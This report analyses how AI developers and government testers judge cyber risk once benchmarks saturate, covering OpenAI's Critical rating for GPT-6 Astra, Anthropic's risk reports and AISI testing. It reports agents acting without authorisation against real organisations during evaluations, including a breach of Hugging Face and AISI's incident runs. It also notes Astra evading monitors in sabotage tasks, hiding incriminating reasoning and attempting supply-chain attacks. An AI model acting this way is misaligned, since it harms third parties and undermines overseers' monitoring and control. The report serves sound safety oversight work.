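Anthropic's 85% threshold for CoBench is similar to a forecast recorded in advance, because the company published it in August and applied it to Mythos 5.1 in September. Such thresholds only work if the developer keeps to them. If a model crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, thezvi would expect the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He accepts that good evidence can justify a change, but wants much stronger evidence for one made while a decision is pending.

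### What transcripts of solved tasks still reveal

Two models can both solve a task, one directly and the other after a dozen dead ends. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions, tested whether such differences reveal which model is more capable. The researchers used old results to simulate saturation. For each half-year, they took seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references, and counted a task as saturated if the three best references had all solved it.

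The researchers then tried to predict the ability of eight newer models in each of two periods, late 2025 and early 2026. Their methods could use only transcripts in which a model had solved a saturated task, so they could not rely on the score. The researchers checked the predictions against the models' results on the remaining, harder tasks. The cyber tasks came from Cybench and InterCode, and the study also covered science, mathematics and coding.

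The table gives the average squared error of each method, so lower is better. The baseline assumes that every new model is as capable as the average reference.

| Method | All four fields | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Simple features, such as transcript length | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| Numerical representation of the text | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| AI judge scores one transcript at a time | 1.01 | 1.48 |
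| AI judge compares two transcripts | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Comparing transcripts in pairs reduced the error to about a fifth of the baseline's. In cyber, two of the other methods did worse than the baseline, so reading transcripts helps only with a suitable method. The square root of the error is the size of a typical miss, about half a unit of ability for the paired comparisons and 1.2 units for the baseline. Under the simple exam formula, if the true chance of success is 50%, an ability estimate that is half a unit too high would give a prediction of 62%, and one that is 1.2 units too high would give 77%.

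In the cyber transcripts, hiding either the model's reasoning or its tool use from the judge made the error almost four times as large, while hiding the model's ordinary messages made no significant difference. A developer can see its own model's reasoning, but outside testers often can't. On coding tasks, the comparisons still beat the baseline for all six closed models in the study when the researchers hid the reasoning. They did not repeat this check on cyber tasks.

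The method failed in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared and developers would have needed it most. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers tested their method on mathematics from that period, using judges and reference models from late 2024. The average squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models but 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges underestimated all five reasoning models, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On the exam formula, an underestimate of 2.5 units turns a true 50% chance of success into a prediction of about 8%.

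The unfamiliar reasoning text explains at most part of this failure. Removing it only reduced the error to 3.37, and that improvement could have been chance. The cyber results begin only in late 2025, so the study doesn't show whether the method would still work after a similar change in cyber. It's also unclear how well the method works on a test with no hard tasks left, because the researchers used the harder tasks to measure the reference models. A developer would first have to measure its older models on another test. Paired comparisons could give an early warning that a new model is stronger than its score suggests, but a reassuring result wouldn't be conclusive.

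### Published admissions of uncertainty

In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that its judgments relied increasingly on subjective impressions. It had also found mistakes late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and it was "not confident" that it had found all such problems. It concluded that the model could not dramatically accelerate AI research, but it was less confident in this than it had been for any earlier model.

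Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still rates the risk from automated research as low, but the company is less confident than before because its most concrete tests are saturated and it sees early signs of possible acceleration. Its indicators also lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent change. The report came out on 14 August but covers only the period up to 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes.

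The report also corrects an older judgment about safeguards. For eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on a large set of conversations with contractors. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic then raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low". No capability test would have revealed this gap, because the fault did not involve the models' capabilities.

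The change that drew the most attention was in Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model itself takes harmful actions its developer did not intend. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". In April, it kept that rating in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview but judged the risk to be higher than for earlier models. In June, it corrected the rating in the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low". Anthropic then raised the rating to "low" in its August report and kept it there in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

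Anthropic changed this rating because the incidents in its cyber evaluations had made it less certain how its models behave. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but thezvi finds some of them unconvincing and leans towards "medium". The rating doesn't measure hacking skill, since a model that is worse at hacking could be more likely to do harm unprompted. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's strongest model at hacking when it came out, but that conclusion came from separate tests.

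## What do companies do when a test can no longer rule a danger out?

The simplest safety argument for a weak model is that it can't cause serious harm, whatever its users ask it to do. A developer who can show this doesn't need filters, monitoring or trust in its customers. The argument stops working once the model passes tests of dangerous abilities, and every alternative takes more work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI could no longer make this argument about its best model's hacking skills. It published enough about its decisions before and after that point to show what they were based on.

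### The argument from inability

AISI published a template for this argument in November 2024. Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, gave it the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer has identified the ways in which a model could cause serious harm through cyberattacks.
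2. A model able to cause harm in one of these ways could also complete certain test tasks.
3. A model able to complete those tasks would have done so in the developer's test setup.
4. The model did not complete them.

If all four premises are true, the model can't cause the harm. Weak scaffolds, small token budgets and sandbagging can make the third premise false. Saturation makes the fourth false, even if the other three are true.

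An obvious fix is to switch to harder tasks that the model fails. This restores the fourth premise but weakens the second. A model that can't solve a beginner's puzzle is almost certainly harmless, but one that can't break into a fully protected phone could still attack thousands of companies that run old software. A developer can always find a test hard enough for its model to fail, but the harder the test, the weaker the evidence that a model that fails it is safe.

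### What OpenAI means by "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for linking models' abilities to safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a model has "High" cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It can do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems with extra protection against attack) or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations.

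A model is "Critical" if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

The main differences are how well the targets are protected and how little help the model needs. The definitions contain no numbers, so OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target "hardened".

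OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026. After that, it could no longer argue that its best models lacked dangerous hacking skills, only that they lacked the most dangerous ones.

### July: why GPT-5.6 stayed below Critical

OpenAI rated all three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) High. It used two fixed tests for that rating, its internal puzzles and CVE-Bench. Sol solved 96.7% of the puzzles, which OpenAI had selected because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. OpenAI also reported results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro, but only for information, and it set no rating thresholds for them.

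OpenAI assigned only one evaluation, VulnLMP, to the Critical level. In it, the model worked on real, widely used software, including browsers, and could pursue many lines of research in parallel, sometimes for days. The model had to choose where to look, build its own tools and discard misleading crashes. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead, and required reproducible proof before accepting that a flaw affected security.

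Sol found credible memory flaws in hardened software and in some cases gained partial control over what the program did. GPT-5.5 had only been able to crash the program with one flaw, while Sol used it to reach a controlled step towards an exploit. But Sol never produced a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judgement, such as deciding which leads deserved a lot of effort, and treated the result as evidence against a Critical rating. It did not rely on VulnLMP results for Terra and Luna, reasoning that these smaller models did worse than Sol on tests such as the internal puzzles.

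Outside testers gave some support. Irregular found that Sol was still limited in attacking hardened targets and organising an operation, and AISI judged it capable of attacking at least small, weakly protected company networks once it had a foothold.

This was a reasonable use of the argument from inability, but a fragile one. Sol had got further than its predecessor on the same kind of work, and the skill it still lacked might improve suddenly. Its measured success rate on FrontierCyber challenges also rose within two months, from the 10% (19 of 197) that Irregular reported in July to the 15% (34 of 226) in OpenAI's September system card. A different mix of challenges, a better setup or a later version of Sol could explain the increase, but the July figure was clearly not a definitive measure of Sol's ability.

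### September: why GPT-6 Astra became Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) it confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then it had retired VulnLMP, the only evaluation it had assigned to the Critical level in July, in favour of newer automated tests and work led by experts. The two ratings therefore rest on different evidence:

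| Evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Nearly all internal puzzles solved; three harder tests for information only | Perfect score on ExploitBench; large gains on newer tests |
| Open-ended work on real software | VulnLMP: useful leads but no complete exploit | Expert-led tests: working exploits for a browser and an operating system |
| Irregular's finding on the best-protected targets | Continued limitations | No successful attack on fully hardened targets |
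| OpenAI's rating | High | Critical |

The fixed tests showed that Astra was much stronger than Sol, but most couldn't show that it met the definition of Critical. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro use known flaws, while the first condition requires unknown ones. Two of OpenAI's internal tests come closer to testing that condition. All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were previously unknown, and during the test on recent V8 flaws, Astra discovered and used two more that nobody had planted.

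The expert-led work, in which Astra received no human ideas, matches the definition best. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's protective layers and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it found several unknown flaws and, within 12 hours, used what it had found to turn ordinary user access into full control. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave each kind of evidence, but without these results it would have had little direct proof that Astra could defeat hardened targets unaided.

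OpenAI describes success on one browser and one operating system, which is still little evidence for a definition that requires "many" systems. It withholds their names because some users may not have installed the fixes. It also doesn't report how Sol would have done in the same setup, with up to 64 subagents, so the comparison doesn't separate improvement in the model from any improvement in the test.

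Irregular's result counts against the rating, because it saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets in FrontierCyber. Between July and September, the outside evidence on this question changed much less than OpenAI's rating did. Irregular may have used a weaker setup or better-protected targets than OpenAI's experts did, but a strict reader could still have argued that Astra had not yet met the definition. OpenAI was right to give the successes more weight than the failures. AISI's later tests on Zero Energy supported the rating and addressed the second condition, which OpenAI's expert-led work had tested less directly.

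### Did OpenAI pause Astra?

OpenAI paused a major training run over cyber risks, as some headlines said. But several pauses are easy to confuse, and the first had nothing to do with Astra's abilities.

In July, OpenAI models compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal cyber evaluation at OpenAI. Astra was not one of those models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, cites this incident and the early findings about Astra as separate reasons for the company's tighter controls.

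| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused internal work with it that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
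| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |

Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* also separates the two causes, and notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold. The long hold applied to future versions of Astra, so it didn't stop OpenAI from finishing the version it released in September. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but it never stopped all work on the model. The release began 27 days after the first warning.

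### What the rating changed

The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and restricted access to them. It also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, and monitors that alert people who can stop a task. These measures address the danger that the model itself takes a harmful action, which restrictions on customers cannot prevent.

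For the public release, OpenAI made the model refuse more requests and applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky. It also added a system that reads the model's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop a task. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

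OpenAI released Astra despite its "Critical" rating, first to a limited set of organisations, and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users and through its programming interface within days. It restricted only advanced cybersecurity work, first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. "Critical" therefore describes how much protection OpenAI thinks a model needs, and doesn't mean the company considers it too dangerous to sell.

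### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking skill, even though it had no comparable rating. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, revised early that year, did not make cyber one of the main risk categories, so no cyber threshold required the company to hold a model back. The release was more cautious than Astra's, although Astra did far better on ExploitBench.

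Anthropic's decision shows that a company can act on a danger its policy doesn't list, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so again. A written threshold gives them something to hold the company to, even if the wording leaves room for judgement. In the five months between the two releases, software makers also had time to fix flaws, and developers had time to improve their safeguards.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a safety margin. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the critical level for cyber when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. Google runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the threshold in 2025. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might within months, and it sped up its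 work on safeguards.

Amazon could still argue that its Nova Premier model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework sets a threshold for models that would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. In 2025, Amazon assessed Nova Premier with automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, and concluded that it was safe to release. That conclusion is easier to support for a model that trails the frontier, because existing tests are still hard enough for it to fail.

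### Choosing a response

Precautionary classification means treating a model as dangerous when the developer can't show that it isn't. The case for it depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose extra precautions cost *c*, a missed danger would cost *L*, and the precautions would prevent that loss completely. If the probability that the model is dangerous is *p*, the precautions are worthwhile when:

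*p* > *c* / *L*

If missing the danger would be 25 times as bad as acting unnecessarily, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 4%. OpenAI's announcement on 7 August fits this reasoning, because a false alarm would have slowed its work for only a few weeks.

Precautionary ratings may become permanent. If a company rates every new model as potentially Critical because its tests are saturated, the rating no longer distinguishes between models any better than the tests do. The company still needs evidence to decide which models require even stronger protection and which precautions it can drop.

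A safety margin avoids some last-minute decisions, but it has to be large enough for the pace of progress. AISI estimated in February that time horizons for hacking doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a developer tests its models every six months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, between tests, so the alert would have to go off at no more than about 40% of the task length the developer considers dangerous. Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend, so even this margin might have been too small. The developer also needs a scale for measuring both the alert level and the dangerous level. OpenAI has numerical guides for some of its biology tests, based partly on surveys of experts, but it had no comparable figure for Critical cyber capability.

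Restricted access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model and gives defenders time to repair their software. That time is limited because other developers catch up. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on AISI's ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier. Restricting customer access also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal OpenAI test, with safeguards reduced to measure their full ability.

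Safeguards let a company release a capable model widely, but the company must then show that they work. On OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by almost four fifths.

Adding a single layer is still not enough against someone who can keep trying. Suppose a second filter stops 90% of the requests that Astra fails to refuse, so that 0.85% of all attempts get through both. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would then have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns across conversations and can take action against accounts, which limits how often someone can try. It also argues that severe harm requires a long chain of successful steps, so one harmful answer would rarely be enough.

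When a developer relies on safeguards, its argument changes from claiming that the model can't carry out an attack to claiming that attackers can't get past the protections. Tests of that claim can saturate too. OpenAI has dropped some of its tests of prompt injection, in which attackers use hidden instructions to try to take control of a model, because recent models pass them. On another test, which checks whether users can override higher-priority instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of the attacks. These tests don't measure cyber misuse directly, but they illustrate the difficulty of interpreting such a high score, which may mean that the protection is excellent or that the simulated attackers are too weak.

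Monitoring can also fail, because it depends partly on what the model reveals. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors during sabotage tasks when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI rates Astra as better aligned than Sol, but also found it less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If a company relies on monitors because its capability tests are saturated, those monitors may also become less effective as models improve.

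It seems best to combine measures, starting with those that can be in place soonest. A company can tighten internal security and limit access within days, but building and testing safeguards good enough for a wide release takes longer. OpenAI roughly followed this order with Astra. OpenAI's later outline, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also assigns different protections to different stages, starting with isolated test environments during research.

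OpenAI now wants developers to make the full argument earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before they continue a training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a long-term goal and accepts that they may be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The change makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, because an assessment just before release would come too late to prevent an accident during training or testing.

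### Companies judge themselves

OpenAI earns money from releasing the model, and it also designs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, based partly on a safeguards report that OpenAI publishes only in summary, and then the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI can reply that it gave Astra its most serious rating despite Irregular's mixed findings and before any outside body required it to. This is some evidence that its assessments aren't merely self-serving. But OpenAI still released Astra publicly two days later, so the rating cost it much less than withholding Astra would have. A case in which the evidence pointed to an expensive delay of many months would be a stronger test of its independence.

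OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, with rules for conflicts of interest and disputes. The case that a model is safe now depends mostly on these three areas. OpenAI still decides the cyber rating itself.

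### Thresholds are vague

AI Lab Watch criticises OpenAI's High cyber level as vague and its Critical level as extremely high. It thinks High's focus on automation could miss a model that makes human attackers far more effective without replacing them. It also finds it unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards must provide, which matters more now that OpenAI relies on them for a Critical model.

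The objection about human attackers is convincing. A model that lets one expert do the work of twenty but needs that expert's advice at every stage would meet neither condition for Critical, although it could be more dangerous than a model that works alone but slowly.

Precise thresholds would bring a different problem. If OpenAI had defined Critical in 2025 as a score of 90% on a particular benchmark, the benchmark might have saturated for reasons unrelated to real attacks, or a developer might have trained its model to score just below 90%. Broad wording can survive a change of tests, as it did when OpenAI retired VulnLMP. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reflects this looser connection between tests and levels in its headings, which describe the biology tests as "used to assess" a level but the cyber tests only as "used to inform the assessment" of Critical.

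A company could keep the broad definition and say in advance what evidence would meet it. For example, it could commit to a Critical rating if a model, within a week and without human ideas, builds working exploits for the current official release of at least three of ten hardened products. It could replace the products every few months while keeping the rule. Readers would then know whether two successes, such as Astra's browser and operating system, were enough.

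In its next policy, OpenAI may address what to do when a test can no longer rule a danger out. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* with its own risk tiers for cyber offence and loss of control. Having two documents with different risk tiers could make it harder for outsiders to tell which rule a decision follows.

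### Caution withholds tools from defenders

The same skills that make Astra dangerous would also help a company find flaws in its own software. OpenAI warns that its new checks can slow or stop legitimate security work, and sometimes long tasks that have little to do with security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

The delay may do harm if defenders have only a short time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give defenders an advantage before strong attack tools become widely available. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it argued that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that this advantage might shrink. Astra's exploits two months later suggest the advantage shrank quickly.

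AI Lab Watch offers another reason for wider access. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model after misuse, and small attacks will probably come to light before large ones. This is a fair argument for moderately capable models. It is weaker for a model that could help someone build a self-spreading attack on widely used software, a scenario in OpenAI's risk analysis, because most of the damage could occur before the company withdrew the model. The argument also fails if someone steals the model's parameters.

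Giving approved defenders earlier and fuller access answers much of the objection, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this. Large companies are likely to benefit first, since they can more easily prove who they are and have staff to use the model. Volunteers who maintain open-source software that many other programs depend on may wait longer. Access also won't help much if defenders can't use the results. Patching already lags far behind discovery, so help with repairs may help maintainers more than a stronger tool for finding flaws.

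### Combining uncertain evidence

Astra's assessment combined benchmark scores, expert work and an outside laboratory's findings, which did not all agree. OpenAI hasn't published a rule for weighing them. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain factors in which each link represents how strongly one factor affects another. New evidence about one factor updates the probability of every factor connected to it. They illustrate the method with phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money.

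Suppose, for example, that a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. It runs two difficult tests with the same scaffold, and it is 70% confident that the scaffold is good enough. A model with the ability would fail each test 10% of the time with a good scaffold and 90% of the time with a poor one. A model without the ability would always fail.

The model fails the first test, and the probability that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 7.8%. It then fails the second. If the developer treats the two failures as independent, it calculates a probability of 2.8%. But both tests used the same scaffold, so a poor scaffold could explain both failures. A network that includes this connection gives:

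- Chance that a dangerous model fails both tests: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 25%
- Chance that the model is dangerous after both failures: (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 5.9%

With the 4% threshold from the earlier example, the developer who included the connection would take precautions, but the one who ignored it would not. The network also handles a saturated test sensibly, because a pass doesn't change the probability if dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to pass.

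The main weakness of such a network is its inputs. Developers have few real cases to show how often a dangerous model fails a test, so most of the inputs would be expert guesses. A final probability of 5.9% looks much more precise than those guesses are. A company that wanted to release its model could also adjust them until it got the result it wanted, unless it had published them beforehand.

The method still shows which guess matters most. In the example, raising confidence in the scaffold from 70% to 90% lowers the final probability from 5.9% to 2.2%, which is below the threshold. The developer would learn more from repeating one test with a better scaffold than from running a third test with the old one.

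## What do governments and outside testers add?

Outside testers can catch what a developer misses in its own model, but only if they have access to it. AISI and CAISI have no published legal power to demand that access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from British testers, and for a few weeks AISI's early access was in doubt.

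### What an outsider can do that a developer can't

A company comparing its model with a competitor's usually has to use the public version, with the safeguards on, or rely on the competitor's published scores. Government testers can ask every company to switch the safeguards off. AISI and CAISI did this with closed American models for a comparison in July 2026, according to CAISI (2026), so low scores were less likely to be caused simply by refusals.

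Private tasks also protect against contamination, and governments can go further by using secret information. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed testers are uniquely able to build national security information into their evaluations. An intelligence agency may know, for example, which steps of an attack hold up real intruders, while a company has to guess. But outsiders can't check a classified test for broken tasks or saturation.

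Independent testers may also publish findings that are unfavourable to a company. OpenAI had found less serious misconduct by GPT-6 Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true because the situations differed, but OpenAI's figure alone would have given readers too favourable a picture.

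Irregular, which Axios describes as working closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, is less independent than AISI because it sells its services to the laboratories whose models it tests and so has a reason to keep them happy. It doesn't simply repeat their conclusions, though, since it reported no successful attack on fully hardened targets by the model that OpenAI rated "Critical". It would show its independence more clearly by publicly calling a model more dangerous than the developer did.

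### Access by invitation

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. AISI has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also worked voluntarily with both institutes on safeguards and gave them deep access to the companies' systems, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

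Testers can lose this access for reasons unrelated to testing. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The reported reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

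The models were already on sale, so AISI could presumably have used them as an ordinary customer. It would have learned something about the safeguards that way, but much less about the models' maximum ability.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had dropped the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The request and its reversal are known from press reports, so the exact terms are unclear. By 10 November AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which requires OpenAI's cooperation.

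Even testers who get access rarely have much time. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy ran for four days. That was enough for this model, but only two typical GPT-6 Astra runs would fit into that time back to back. Testers can run many attempts at once, but that doesn't make a single long attempt any faster. As models take on work that lasts a week or more, a four-day window will cut off the attempts that matter most.

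A tester may also get an early checkpoint of a model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI's first results for Mythos Preview were out of date about a month after the model's launch. AISI learned this only because it tested the model again.

Companies have their own reason to limit testers' access, since each outside copy or login is another way for someone to steal or misuse the model. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, describes balancing access against security as the central challenge of outside testing.

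Anyone can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. CAISI has evaluated several Chinese ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. NIST describes it as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematics. Outsiders therefore have more reliable access to models that trail the frontier than to the models most likely to have a new dangerous ability.

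### One week with Kimi K3

Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights (the model's parameters) by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, while Moonshot could still change its plans. Their main result was that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most capable recent models at hacking.

The clearest evidence came from ExploitBench, the test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. All of Kimi K3's points came from partial progress, because it never achieved full code execution. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If the flaws were independent, Kimi K3's lack of any successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%, far below the leaders'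 49%.

Kimi K3 also fell well short of the leaders on The Last Ones, but on average it got six steps further than GLM-5.2. The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work.

CAISI calls the assessment preliminary. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They also placed Kimi K3 on a general scale of cyber ability, where a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that succeeds half the time would then succeed 91% of the time. Kimi K3's position is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' positions are based on more tasks and more kinds of skill. Its error bar is therefore wider, but still doesn't account for skills that ExploitBench doesn't test.

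The assessment gave defenders a quick, independent comparison, but the institutes had no say over the release. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence. The reassuring part of the result was also soon out of date, because Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

### What the rules require

US government testing of frontier models is voluntary for companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the models. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that a White House official said the framework was finished on time and that talks on next steps would follow. The framework covers models' offensive hacking abilities.

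The White House says the process exists, but that is little evidence of how well it works. If the benchmarks stay classified, outsiders won't know when models have saturated them. The request about British testers also suggests that "voluntary" may understate the government's influence, since a company that depends on official goodwill may find it hard to refuse.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has legally required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess the risk of cyber offence. They should use state-of-the-art elicitation, strong enough to match what realistic attackers could achieve, and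 guard against sandbagging. They should also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they have searched and can't find anyone qualified.

These requirements address weak test setups better than they address saturation. The code doesn't prescribe particular cyber benchmarks or passing scores, which keeps it from going out of date but leaves the company to decide how to interpret a near-perfect score. The exception for a shortage of evaluators could also matter, because few organisations can build a test that the best models still fail.

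Britain's AISI wants to develop good practice with the industry rather than mandate requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). That practice could later inform formal standards. The post names the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner. This is apparently CAISI under a new name.

Institutes also coordinate through an international network whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document in July. Shared methods make results easier to compare between countries, but if every institute uses the same methods, they may all miss the same problems.

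### When the test itself caused an incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the investigation found AI agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

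AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and turned off the filters that block harmful cyber activity, so the agents had not escaped from their sandbox, as CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* points out. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It wasn't sure whether the agents understood that their targets were real or thought they were part of a fictional test.

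About one run in twelve led to unauthorised action, a far higher rate than Anthropic found when it reviewed its own cyber evaluations. AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access, so the higher rate does not show that it was more careless. Ranking the two models by their counts of 17 and two actions would also require knowing how many runs each model made.

Muncaster lists several causes. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet except for permitted purposes, it did not monitor the runs in real time, and the agents were more persistent than expected. The tasks were also close to impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual approaches. This is a problem across the field, because testers build harder tasks when models saturate the easier ones, and very hard tasks can push a capable model to look for a way around them.

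AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says that AISI had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. AISI could now resume most of its work. The models had no internet access in the range tests it published in December.

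According to Reuters, Anthropic also paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" after its own incidents. It briefly halted internal evaluations too, and announced on 31 August that outside testing had resumed. For part of August, then, a leading developer and a leading government tester had both stopped some of the tests most likely to reveal a new danger.

The Australian government drew similar lessons. Its *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) advises testers to limit agents' permissions, use login credentials that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. By that standard, an instruction to stay off the internet would not have been enough to make AISI's test safe.

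### Safer tests and slower answers

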